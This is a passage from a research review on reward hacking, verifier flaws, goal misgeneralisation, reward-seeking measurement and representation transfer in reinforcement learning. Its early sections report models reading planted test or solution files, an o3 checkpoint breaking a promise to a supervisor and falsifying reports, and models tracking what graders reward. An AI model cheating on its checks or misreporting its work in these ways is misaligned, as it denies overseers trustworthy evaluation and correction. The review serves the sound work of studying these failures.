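| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Don't exploit a possible leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
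|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column is hard to interpret because an agent that gets no warning may reasonably think it can use any file it finds. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The second column is closer to real use, where a designer can ask for honest work but can't name a flaw she doesn't know about. This general request for honest work roughly halved the rate for four of the five models.

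How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the kind of opportunity. Roth and colleagues ran four of these models on two other benchmarks. On one, whose tasks were impossible to pass without cheating, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On the other, they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted folders and the lowest on the impossible tasks. So none of these benchmarks measures a model's honesty in general, and none shows whether a model is reward-seeking, meaning that it acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

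### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out how a faulty verifier affects training. They assume that it accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of all answers that it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is p, but the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 60%, the reward goes up and the share of correct answers falls from 35% to 32%. In general, correctness falls whenever

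p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

They also derive when q grows. Divide the answers into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected answers (N), and let s be the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make a group more likely. For a model that follows the reward's gradient exactly, q grows if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

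The second term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also makes accepted errors more likely relative to correct answers. This could happen if the verifier checks only the last line, because learning to write a good last line may raise the probability of accepted errors more than that of correct answers.

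Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not enough to identify wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B. The model receives the same rewards whether both are right or B is wrong, so the training record is the same in both cases. More data from the same verifier cannot distinguish them. A person who reads the answers may be able to, but only by using knowledge the verifier did not supply.

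Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers for correctness and adjust training to make the known errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. They tested this on a small language model that had to replace every digit in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The researchers had first trained the model on examples that included many such errors, so the experiment shows that audits can work but not how many a large model would need.

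### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

A verifier may have many flaws, and a designer who knew which one a model would exploit could fix that one before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from a flaw's exposure:

exposure = number of answers per training step × how often the model produces the flawed answer × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. One kind of empty answer makes up 1% of them, and a judge accepts it 90% of the time. A second kind makes up 4%, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. On average, the judge accepts about 2.3 answers of the first kind per step and 6.1 of the second, so the model should exploit the second kind first, even though the judge is more likely to reject it.

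Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems in 36 runs, using seven language models as judges. In 12 of the runs, the model exploited a flaw, and each time the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified this first flaw in six of the 12 runs, and the model's own habits alone identified it in two.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The researchers trained the model with GRPO, which gives an answer more credit if most of the others in its group fail. In a group of eight answers of which a share a is accepted, the credit for an accepted answer is

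√(7(1 − a)/(8a))

This is about 2.47 if the judge accepts one of the eight and 0.54 if it accepts six, so an empty answer that fools the judge is worth most on problems the model rarely solves. This may also help explain why the models in the other studies cheated more on harder tasks, though some of those models may have learned to cheat in a different way.

The method is better at predicting which flaw the model will exploit first than whether it will exploit any. The model almost never produced flawed answers by itself, so the researchers had to add some to its earlier training. Without them, it exploited no flaws within 300 steps.

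### Whether better checks and repeated revision are enough

Many researchers regard these failures as ordinary bugs. When designers find a fault in a reward or verifier, they can fix it and train again.

Fixing the check works well when the designer knows exactly what it should have required. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one with the verifier that accepted lists and one with a verifier that renamed the trains first. The first copy increasingly earned reward for answers that failed the renaming test, while the second hardly ever did. Thaman restricted access to files and made the tests harder to alter, which cut the average rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models' success rate barely changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%.

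Revision also works better with well-chosen tests. He and Dragan's system, which proposes test environments to the designer, did better than picking environments at random or by difficulty. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other cars where the current reward led to a crash. But the designers in this experiment were simulated and had a true reward to consult, while a real designer may be unsure what she wants in an unusual situation.

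Fixing one flaw can also leave another for the model to exploit. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one flawed kind of answer, and each time the model exploited another. They had recorded their predictions in advance and correctly identified the replacement in three of the four runs. In some other runs, the model later switched from one flaw to a second, even though the judge had not changed, because the judge accepted the second more often. Exposure measured before training does not predict these later changes. Thaman likewise expects simple restrictions to help less as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

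The larger difficulty is recognising a failure. The proof by Moya and colleagues implies that revision needs information about correctness from outside the verifier. An expert can supply it for a mathematics problem by checking the answer. For the humanoid, a person can see at once that hopping backwards is not walking, but the vision-language model used as a judge in that study was less reliable. On the highest-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost twice as much as on weaker ones, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23. These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that automatic revision may lose reliable feedback just as the policies become good.

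People's judgments are not always reliable either. In preference-based reward learning, people compare clips of the robot's behavior, and they could not have judged how hard it was pressing on the patient's arm if the video did not show it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving automatic judges the measurements that a task depends on, such as speed. Here, that would be force, but a designer who knew to measure force could also have put a limit on it in the reward.

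## Whether a trained agent pursues the task it was rewarded for

A correct reward does not determine what an agent will do in a new situation. Suppose the designer of the coffee robot has set the right penalty for breaking the vase, but in every training room the vase stands in the main corridor. The robot learns to stay out of the main corridor. This earns as much reward as watching for the vase, so the reward does not push the robot to watch for the vase instead. When somebody moves the vase to the side passage, the robot runs it over.

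Some researchers expect training to produce an agent that represents its reward and tries to obtain it. Others think reward only shapes behaviour during training, and that the agent may end up pursuing something that was not part of the reward function, such as staying out of a corridor.

### Reward as a goal and reward as a force

The best-known argument for the second view is Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses the reward when it can have either the reward or the completed task, but not both. The coffee robot, for example, would have to choose between delivering coffee with the reward switched off and pressing a hidden button that adds 1 to the reward counter.

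The argument depends on how training works. After each run, a basic policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy's parameters by

α Σ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where α sets the size of the change, Gₜ is the return that followed action aₜ, and ∇ log π is the direction that makes that action more likely. The return only scales the change. A high return makes the robot more likely to repeat what it did, but the robot never receives the return as an input, and the formula plays no part once training ends. If the robot never pressed the hidden button in training, no update reinforced pressing it. Turner concludes that reward chisels habits of thought into a network, and that trained agents will not come to value reward for its own sake.

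This argument does not fully support the conclusion, because an agent that generalises can act on a possibility it has never tried. For example, a language model that has read about how companies train such models could look for the grader's tests at its first opportunity.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports another objection, from the writer Gwern, that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For example, an agent that plans with a learned model may predict the reward for each course of action and choose the highest. In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which don't plan this way. The essay still covers GRPO, a common training method for language models, which belongs to the same family.

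Part of the dispute is about the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, which determines through feedback which target states the agent acquires. For the coffee robot, the success metric is the return, and a target state might be "at the window desk with coffee". Once training stops, only the target states affect what the robot does. An agent that keeps learning while it works, as people do, pursues its target states while feedback continues to shape them.

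### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the right instead of collecting the coin. In this kind of failure, which became known as goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking because the reward for reaching the coin was correct.

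*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that putting the coin elsewhere in 2% of that game's training levels was enough to prevent the failure. But a designer can only do this if she knows which accidental pattern the agent might pick up, so it would help to predict the pattern from the training itself.

### Predicting what a maze agent will go for

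In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes. Each maze contained a goal object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. Some agents trained on one goal object and others on two in succession, for 3 million steps per object. For 190 agents, some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that did not affect the reward.

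The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Adding one colour and two shapes gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent attempted each pair 100 times. Training had never required a choice between the objects in most of these pairs, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

To check whether each agent's choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model from preference learning, with these scores in place of total rewards. Under this model, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should choose A over C about 88% of the time. For the 108 agents trained without distractors, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the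 remaining pairs.

The scores also showed what the agents had learned to go for:

- Shape mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Image-processing networks of this type are known to favour shape.
- Features of the first goal kept their value after training on the second, even if the second goal didn't share them.
- A feature that both goals shared gained extra value, while the new feature of the second goal gained less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

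Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It summarises an agent by a vector w of ten numbers and gives an object with features φ the value

v(φ) = φ · Sw

where S is a matrix that determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and which features it confuses. The model simulates training by changing w to raise the probability of reaching the goal, plus a bonus for randomness with weight τ. The bonus stops the goal's value from growing beyond 1/τ. If training on a goal φ continues until its value reaches that limit, the value of any other object φ′ changes by

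(1/τ − v(φ)) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ)/(φ · SSᵀφ)

The first factor is how far the goal's value still has to rise. The second is how similar the other object is to the goal.

For example, suppose that 1/τ is 5, all values start at 0, the agent never confuses features, and shapes count four times as much as colours in SSᵀ. Training on a red cross raises the value of "cross" by 4 and the value of "red" by 1. If the next goal is a red ring, its value is already 1 because it is red, so only 4 points remain to be divided between "ring" and "red":

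| Training | Cross | Ring | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Red ring only | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Given a choice between a blue cross and a blue ring, the agent trained in both stages chooses the cross about 69% of the times it reaches either one, even though it was most recently rewarded for reaching a ring. An agent trained in the opposite order prefers the ring.

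The model used the same 57 fitted settings for all 298 agents and predicted their choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, including one based only on the last stage of training. Settings fitted to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents.

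The evidence comes from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each training sequence. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. That suits coloured shapes, but a goal such as "keep a promise unless it endangers someone" may not split into features whose values can be added.

### Training where the two goals lead to different behaviour

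A designer can also make the training situations harder for an agent with the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to the corner works nearly as well as going to the cheese. The researchers call a maze distinguishing if a mouse pursuing the wrong goal can do worse there than one pursuing the right goal.

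Suppose 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing, and the mouse could get a return of 0.8 in every maze. If it always goes to the corner and never finds cheese elsewhere, its average return is 0.792. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could therefore produce this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version for returns between 0 and 1. If the share of distinguishing mazes is no larger than the error allowed in training, some policy within that error pursues the wrong goal perfectly. After training, its average loss exceeds βC, where β is the new share of distinguishing mazes and C is a loss that pursuing the wrong goal can exceed in each of them. This proves only that such a policy exists. Which policy the agent learns depends on the network, as the preference for shapes over colours illustrates.

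Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent gets. An adversary chooses the mazes in which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimise it:

minimise over π: max over mazes θ of [max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)]

where V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in maze θ. An agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0.8 whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes, however rare they were originally.

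The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return for any mixture of mazes. This is because the agent in the basic version can see the whole maze, so a perfect policy would have zero regret in every maze. A policy within ε of that minimum gets a return at most ε below the best possible in any maze, including those in which the corner is empty.

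Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary training in three simulated environments. In two of them, agents trained the ordinary way learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough. The regret-based methods stored mazes with high estimated regret and replayed them, and the most advanced method also edited stored mazes to create similar ones. When that method could calculate the best possible return exactly, its agents learned the right goal at every nonzero share tested, down to one distinguishing maze in 100,000.

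Such a calculation is rarely possible in real training, so the practical methods treated the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a maze as the best possible one. This failed in an environment where the agent used keys to open chests. Training levels usually had few keys and many chests, which made collecting every key sensible, but the test levels had many keys and few chests. An agent seldom got a high return in such levels by chance, so its estimated regret was low, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

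The theorem also assumes that the adversary can produce the distinguishing mazes and that the reward is correct in them. If training uses only mazes with the cheese in the corner, and no edit can move it, the adversary cannot produce a distinguishing maze. If the reward does not penalize breaking the vase, a robot incurs no regret for breaking it.

### When the wrong goal is the grader's approval

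A language model could learn the goal of satisfying the grader, which coincides with the intended goal during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures this tendency, known as reward-seeking. Minimax regret can't remove this goal, because regret is defined by the grader's reward, and a model that always satisfies the grader has no regret in any environment.

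Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. The agent in a well-known boat-racing game went in circles collecting points, but it had no concept of a reward to seek (Meinke, 2026, *Alex Meinke's Shortform*). Conversely, a model that decides not to hard-code the answers to a test because a grader might notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as its designers intended.

To tell the two motives apart, a researcher has to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript quoted by Højmark and colleagues, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

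They instead change the model's beliefs by further training on invented articles, memos and textbooks, about 4,600 for each belief. The documents describe what somebody prefers but never how an AI model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy. The procedure has three steps:

1. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones.
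2. A second copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses single quotation marks.

If the first copy uses them more often, the model is favoring the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues found they needed the second party. In early trials with only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional EU law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership would want it too. A model told only the grader's preference might similarly follow it to please users.

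The researchers first tried the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because that model had not learned its role well.

They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from an OpenAI training run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader over users, the leadership and EU law, though this increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

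Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

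| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise in most runs before it learned either belief, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early checkpoint, both beliefs lowered the rate of broken promises, possibly because all the documents drew attention to honesty. In a second test, where a model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report, the difference was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

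Training that rewards cheating seems to have a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to alter its tests. On one style choice, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

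Højmark and colleagues consider several other explanations for the trend in o3, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, and find none of them adequate. But the trend comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the trend with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

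### Why reward-seeking might spread during training

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

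Variety in training environments could matter because it affects how often each habit can be reinforced. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 runs, and in each environment it can do equally well by learning a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader checks. With one environment, each habit can be reinforced in up to 1,000 runs. With ten environments used equally, each trick is useful in only 100 runs, while working out what the grader checks is useful in all 1,000.

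*Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion earlier with a mathematical toy model. In it, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided training is varied enough. The variety required follows roughly a power law, so each tenfold reduction in the initial probability of such reasoning multiplies the required variety by about the same factor. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that what a trained model learns about graders in one environment must carry over to the others. If every grader works differently, attention to graders may be no more useful than a trick that works in only one environment.

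Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would reinforce about equally. For example, a model might satisfy its grader to prevent its developers from modifying it. It would earn the same reward as a model that valued the grader's approval for its own sake.

### What behaviour reveals about the network

In the maze experiments, researchers inferred goals only from the agents' choices. The ten numbers that Brown and Young fitted to an agent's behaviour predict much of what it will do, even though it has 4.8 million parameters. But they did not look for these numbers in the network, so the agent might store something like a value for "cross", or many separate responses to images that add up to the same preference.

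The experiment with o3 goes further because it changes the model's beliefs about the grader and measures the effect. The results are evidence that these beliefs influence the model's actions, even when its written reasoning doesn't mention the grader. The experiment doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because both motives produce the same behaviour as long as a grader is present. The behaviour could differ once the model believes that nobody is checking.

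Studies of network activity provide more direct evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite two from Anthropic. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training runs, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, researchers used linear probes, which predict a fact from a weighted sum of the network's activations. The probes could distinguish easily exploited environments from others, and the distinction became stronger during training.

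A probe shows that a network contains certain information, but not that the network uses it. Anthropic therefore also suppressed Fable 5's representation of the grader by altering the model's activations. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation had been helping it earn reward. At least in this model, training with reward not only reinforced habits but also left the network with a representation of the grader that affected its actions.

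Turner's definition is stricter and requires an agent to reliably choose reward over completing the task. Turner has also replied that reward hacking nearly always means finding an unintended solution to a task, which is different from pursuing reward for its own sake. The promise test comes closer to the definition. When the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty and the leadership as wanting the task finished, the late checkpoint broke its promise in only 9% of runs, although keeping it meant leaving the task undone. The documents' emphasis on honesty might explain part of the drop from the checkpoint's usual rate. It can't easily explain the 78-percentage-point gap between the two copies, because both sets of documents discussed honesty and differed only in who was supposed to want it.

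## Which representations carry over to new tasks

How much an agent can reuse on a new task depends on what has changed. Jeen describes an agent that controls a thermostat and has learned to keep a house at 22°C. If the owner now wants 18°C, the reward changes, but the house responds to heating as before. If the agent moves to an office that should also be at 22°C, the reward stays the same, but the agent's predictions about heating are wrong.

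The coffee robot could face similar changes, as well as new combinations of familiar tasks:

| Change | Example | What stays valid | What no longer fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reward | A higher penalty for breaking the vase | Predictions of what each route leads to | Values and perhaps the policy |
| New combination | "Mail, then coffee" instead of either alone | Skills for each part | The overall plan |
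| New dynamics | A slippery floor | The statement of the task | Predictions, values and perhaps the policy |
| New appearance | Repainted walls | The task, the predictions and the best route | The link from images to states |

### What theory favours

When only the reward changes, the representations that carry over best are those that keep predictions about what will happen separate from the reward. Successor features and forward–backward (FB) representations do this, as does a world model used for planning. An ordinary policy encodes only the actions that suited the old reward. A goal-conditioned policy can switch to a new goal, but it cannot directly pursue a reward for running at a certain speed.

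Logical representations, such as reward machines, are well suited to tasks that combine familiar elements in new ways. Once a robot can recognise "coffee", "mail" and "desk", a reward machine can specify a task that requires them in an order the robot has never encountered. A task vector can add the rewards for coffee and mail, but it can't require one before the other unless the features record the robot's progress.

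New dynamics are a problem for any agent that relies on learned predictions. If the floor becomes slippery, successor features learned on a dry floor can be wrong for every task at once. The designer's formula or goal still specifies what she wants, but the agent has to relearn how to achieve it. An agent copes better with a new appearance if its state abstraction already ignores details such as the colour of the walls.

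### Zero-shot agents with good and poor data

Most comparisons test agents on new rewards. FB agents do well on these when they train on large, varied recordings, and Jeen tested them with less data. He used 100,000 recorded steps from each of three sources: a program that sought out unfamiliar states, one that learned varied skills, and one that acted at random. The 17 test tasks involved a walker, a four-legged robot, a robot arm and a maze.

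FB did poorly with these small datasets because of how it learns. Its training uses the predicted value of whichever action the policy would choose next, even if that action never occurs in the recordings. Nothing in the data corrects an overestimate, so the policy comes to prefer untested actions. Jeen's remedy adds a penalty to the training objective, which in simplified form is

α(E[maxₐ F(s, a, z) · z] − E[F(s, a, z) · z])

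The first average is over recorded states, the second is over recorded pairs of states and actions, and both are also over many task vectors z. If the recorded action in some state has a predicted value of 0.5 and an untested action has 0.9, the penalty is 0.4α. Training reduces it by lowering the untested action's value or raising the recorded action's value.

In one demonstration, Jeen removed every leftward move from the maze recordings. Ordinary FB could not reach either of two goals, while FB with the penalty reached both. The typical scores across all tasks were:

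| Recorded data | FB | FB with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps from each source | 99 | 148 |
| Full data, unfamiliar states | 389 | 390 |
| Full data, varied skills | 269 | 280 |
| Full data, random actions | 111 | 131 |

The penalty helped most when data were scarce, but it could not make up for uninformative data. Even with the full recordings of random actions, both versions scored only about a third as high as they did with the recordings of unfamiliar states.

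Jeen also compared these agents with conservative Q-learning, the single-task method from which he took the penalty. That method trained on the same small datasets but received the true reward for each task. FB with the penalty still scored 20% higher, although it had to prepare for every task. But on recordings of agents that had been learning a single task, ordinary FB reached only 10% of conservative Q-learning's score, and FB with the penalty reached about 68%.

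A goal-conditioned agent did well in the maze and with the robot arm, where the tasks were to reach a place. It did worse than all the zero-shot methods on walking and running tasks. Its goal for those tasks was the highest-reward state in a sample, and a single state describes running poorly.

### Learning features by predicting the next state

Successor features need a set of state features, and researchers have developed elaborate methods for learning them. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, training an encoder to predict its own vectors, φ, for the next five steps.

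Prediction alone worked less well. A slowly updated copy of the encoder kept the vectors from becoming identical, but they still grew more alike during training, which reduced the range of rewards that the features could express. Jajoo and colleagues therefore added the term

λ‖E[φφᵀ] − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix. The term is zero when each feature has an average square of 1 and the average product of any two features is 0. Even a small weight of λ = 0.01 clearly improved the results.

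They compared this method with FB, with another method based on successor measures, called PSM, and with an untrained encoder. All four used 512 features and the same recordings of an agent seeking unfamiliar states. Averaging the published scores over the four tasks for each robot gives:

| Robot | Untrained | FB | PSM | Next-state prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
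| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
| Four-legged robot | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Point in a maze | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |
| All 16 tasks | 170 | 576 | 580 | 586 |

With only four training runs per method, the overall differences between the three trained methods are too small to matter. The methods differed more on individual tasks. For example, FB scored 977 at making the walker flip, while next-state prediction scored 493.

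Next-state prediction had a clearer advantage on datasets with little variety, where it beat the other methods on five of six. Jajoo and colleagues' explanation, which fits Jeen's diagnosis, is that their encoder learns only from actions in the recordings, while FB's features also depend on guesses about actions that aren't in them. However, they tested each of these datasets only with its original reward, so this is weaker evidence about transfer.

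The method simplifies only feature learning. The agent must then still learn successor features and a policy for each task vector, much as with competing methods.

### Which tasks an agent practises

An agent trained without rewards also needs practice tasks. Bendib and colleagues took task vectors from recorded behaviour, which improved performance by 20% on average and made the choice of features less important. They tried seven ways of learning features, and the gap between the best and worst narrowed when the agents practised on these vectors instead of random ones.

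Agents that practised on vectors from recorded behaviour also stayed fairly stable as the number of features rose from 50 to 1,000. Agents that practised on random vectors got much worse, and with 750 or more features they almost failed on the cheetah and walker tasks. Mixing random vectors with those from recorded behaviour usually lowered scores, so the extra variety did not help agents generalise.

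This may partly reflect the tests, which involved movements such as running, jumping and flipping. Recorded behaviour is a good guide to the movements a body can perform. But Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would get little practice at a useful behaviour that rarely appears in the recordings.

### Finding the reward while acting

Zero-shot tests usually give the agent thousands of scored states from which to compute its task vector. If a person rates the coffee robot only as it works, no such list exists, and the robot has to find out what earns reward. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, use the trained agent itself to explore. At each step it follows the policy for the z that maximises

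ψ(s, z) · ẑ + √β × √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z))

Here ψ(s, z) is the list of successor features, ẑ is the current estimate of the true task vector, and V adds up the features of the states visited so far. The first term favours policies that should earn a high reward, and the second favours policies that lead to unfamiliar features.

For example, suppose each feature marks one region of a building, and a robot following a policy would spend a discounted total of 5 steps in one region. The second term is about 5√β if the robot has been there once and about 0.5√β after 100 visits, so the robot then has less reason to return unless it receives reward there.

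Bagot and colleagues tested this on a 9-by-9 grid with nine features and ten random tasks. The agent found the best policy after about 100 to 150 steps, even with noisy rewards. That is few steps for a grid of 81 squares, but the method has not been tested in larger environments.

The method finds an unknown reward but doesn't improve a weak policy. Exploring task vectors will not help if the features can't express the reward or the agent never learned the right behaviour. Jeen tried to improve weak agents by training them further, without much success. Agents trained first on 100,000 random steps and then on the full recordings of unfamiliar states did no better than agents trained on the full recordings from scratch. Another 250,000 steps of practice in the environment did not consistently improve any method.

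Changing the task vector may work better than retraining the network. Jajoo and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Sikchi and others that fine-tunes this vector and improves on zero-shot performance by 10% to 40%. Fine-tuning can correct a badly chosen vector or find a better policy among those the agent has already learned.

### Unseen combinations of logical tasks

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested whether an agent can follow new reward machines in new mazes. A typical task is "go to a ball, then go to a red square". A network turns the reward machine into a vector for each of its states, and the policy receives the vector for the current state along with what the agent sees. The same policy can therefore follow reward machines of different sizes and shapes.

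During training, random tasks were paired with random mazes, and only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. For instance, the task might be to open a red door in a maze without doors. Agents trained on these pairs solved almost nothing in later tests.

Two regret-based training methods, of the kind Abdel Sadek and colleagues used against goal misgeneralisation, gave much better results with the same policy network. Even the best policy earns nothing on an unsolvable pair of maze and task, so such a pair has no regret, and the pairs stored for replay gradually became almost all solvable. The method that also edits stored pairs, for example by adding a room to the maze or a step to the task, did well even when it started with only single-room mazes and one-step tasks.

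The final test used 150 handmade problems, some of which left part of the task unstated, such as fetching a key before opening a door. Limiting each training task to objects present in its maze made 83.4% of the task-maze pairs solvable. Random training then did as well as the other two methods, at about 92%. Reward machines therefore let an agent recombine what it knows, but only after enough practice on solvable pairs.

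Training on more complex tasks, which could be completed in several ways, lowered success on the handmade problems by about 35%. All the agents used reward machines, so the experiment doesn't show how reward machines compare with sentences or task vectors.

### New dynamics and new images

Jeen tested new dynamics by changing the mass and damping of three simulated robots. The agents trained with mass and damping both set to 0.5 or 1.5 times their usual values, and were tested at the usual values and at double. They could not observe these settings directly. Ordinary FB matched a reference agent on two of the three robots at the usual values, which lie between the two training settings, but did worse than the reference on all three at double, which lies outside that range.

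Jeen then gave FB a memory of the last 32 steps so it could infer how the robot's body was responding. This version matched or outperformed the others in every test. Showing the agent its last four observations and actions instead usually worsened its performance. The robots all obeyed the same physical laws with different settings, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that moves to an entirely different environment.

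An agent's training objective can also affect what carries over. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares deep Q-learning (DQN), which learns values, with PPO, which adjusts a policy directly. Both learned to solve the same maze with almost identical networks. The paper then examines which states produced similar activity inside each network.

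DQN represented symmetric states alike. For the coffee robot, the squares just left and just right of the desk would be symmetric, because moving right from one is like moving left from the other. Bisimulation would distinguish these squares, since it compares the results of the same action in both states. PPO represented states alike if they had the same best action, even in unrelated parts of the maze. A third algorithm learned values as DQN does but collected experience as PPO does, and its representations resembled DQN's. This suggests the learning objective caused the difference.

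Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one of three Atari games, replaced the final layers of the network and trained the agents on another game. Early in training on the new game, DQN usually did better than an agent starting from scratch, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse. DQN gained most when moving from Space Invaders to Breakout, both of which are symmetric from left to right. It did badly when moving from Space Invaders to Pong, which is symmetric from top to bottom.

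Training on rotated images also affected DQN less than it affected PPO. This comparison shows how well each algorithm learns from unusual images, but not whether an agent trained on normal images can handle rotated ones.

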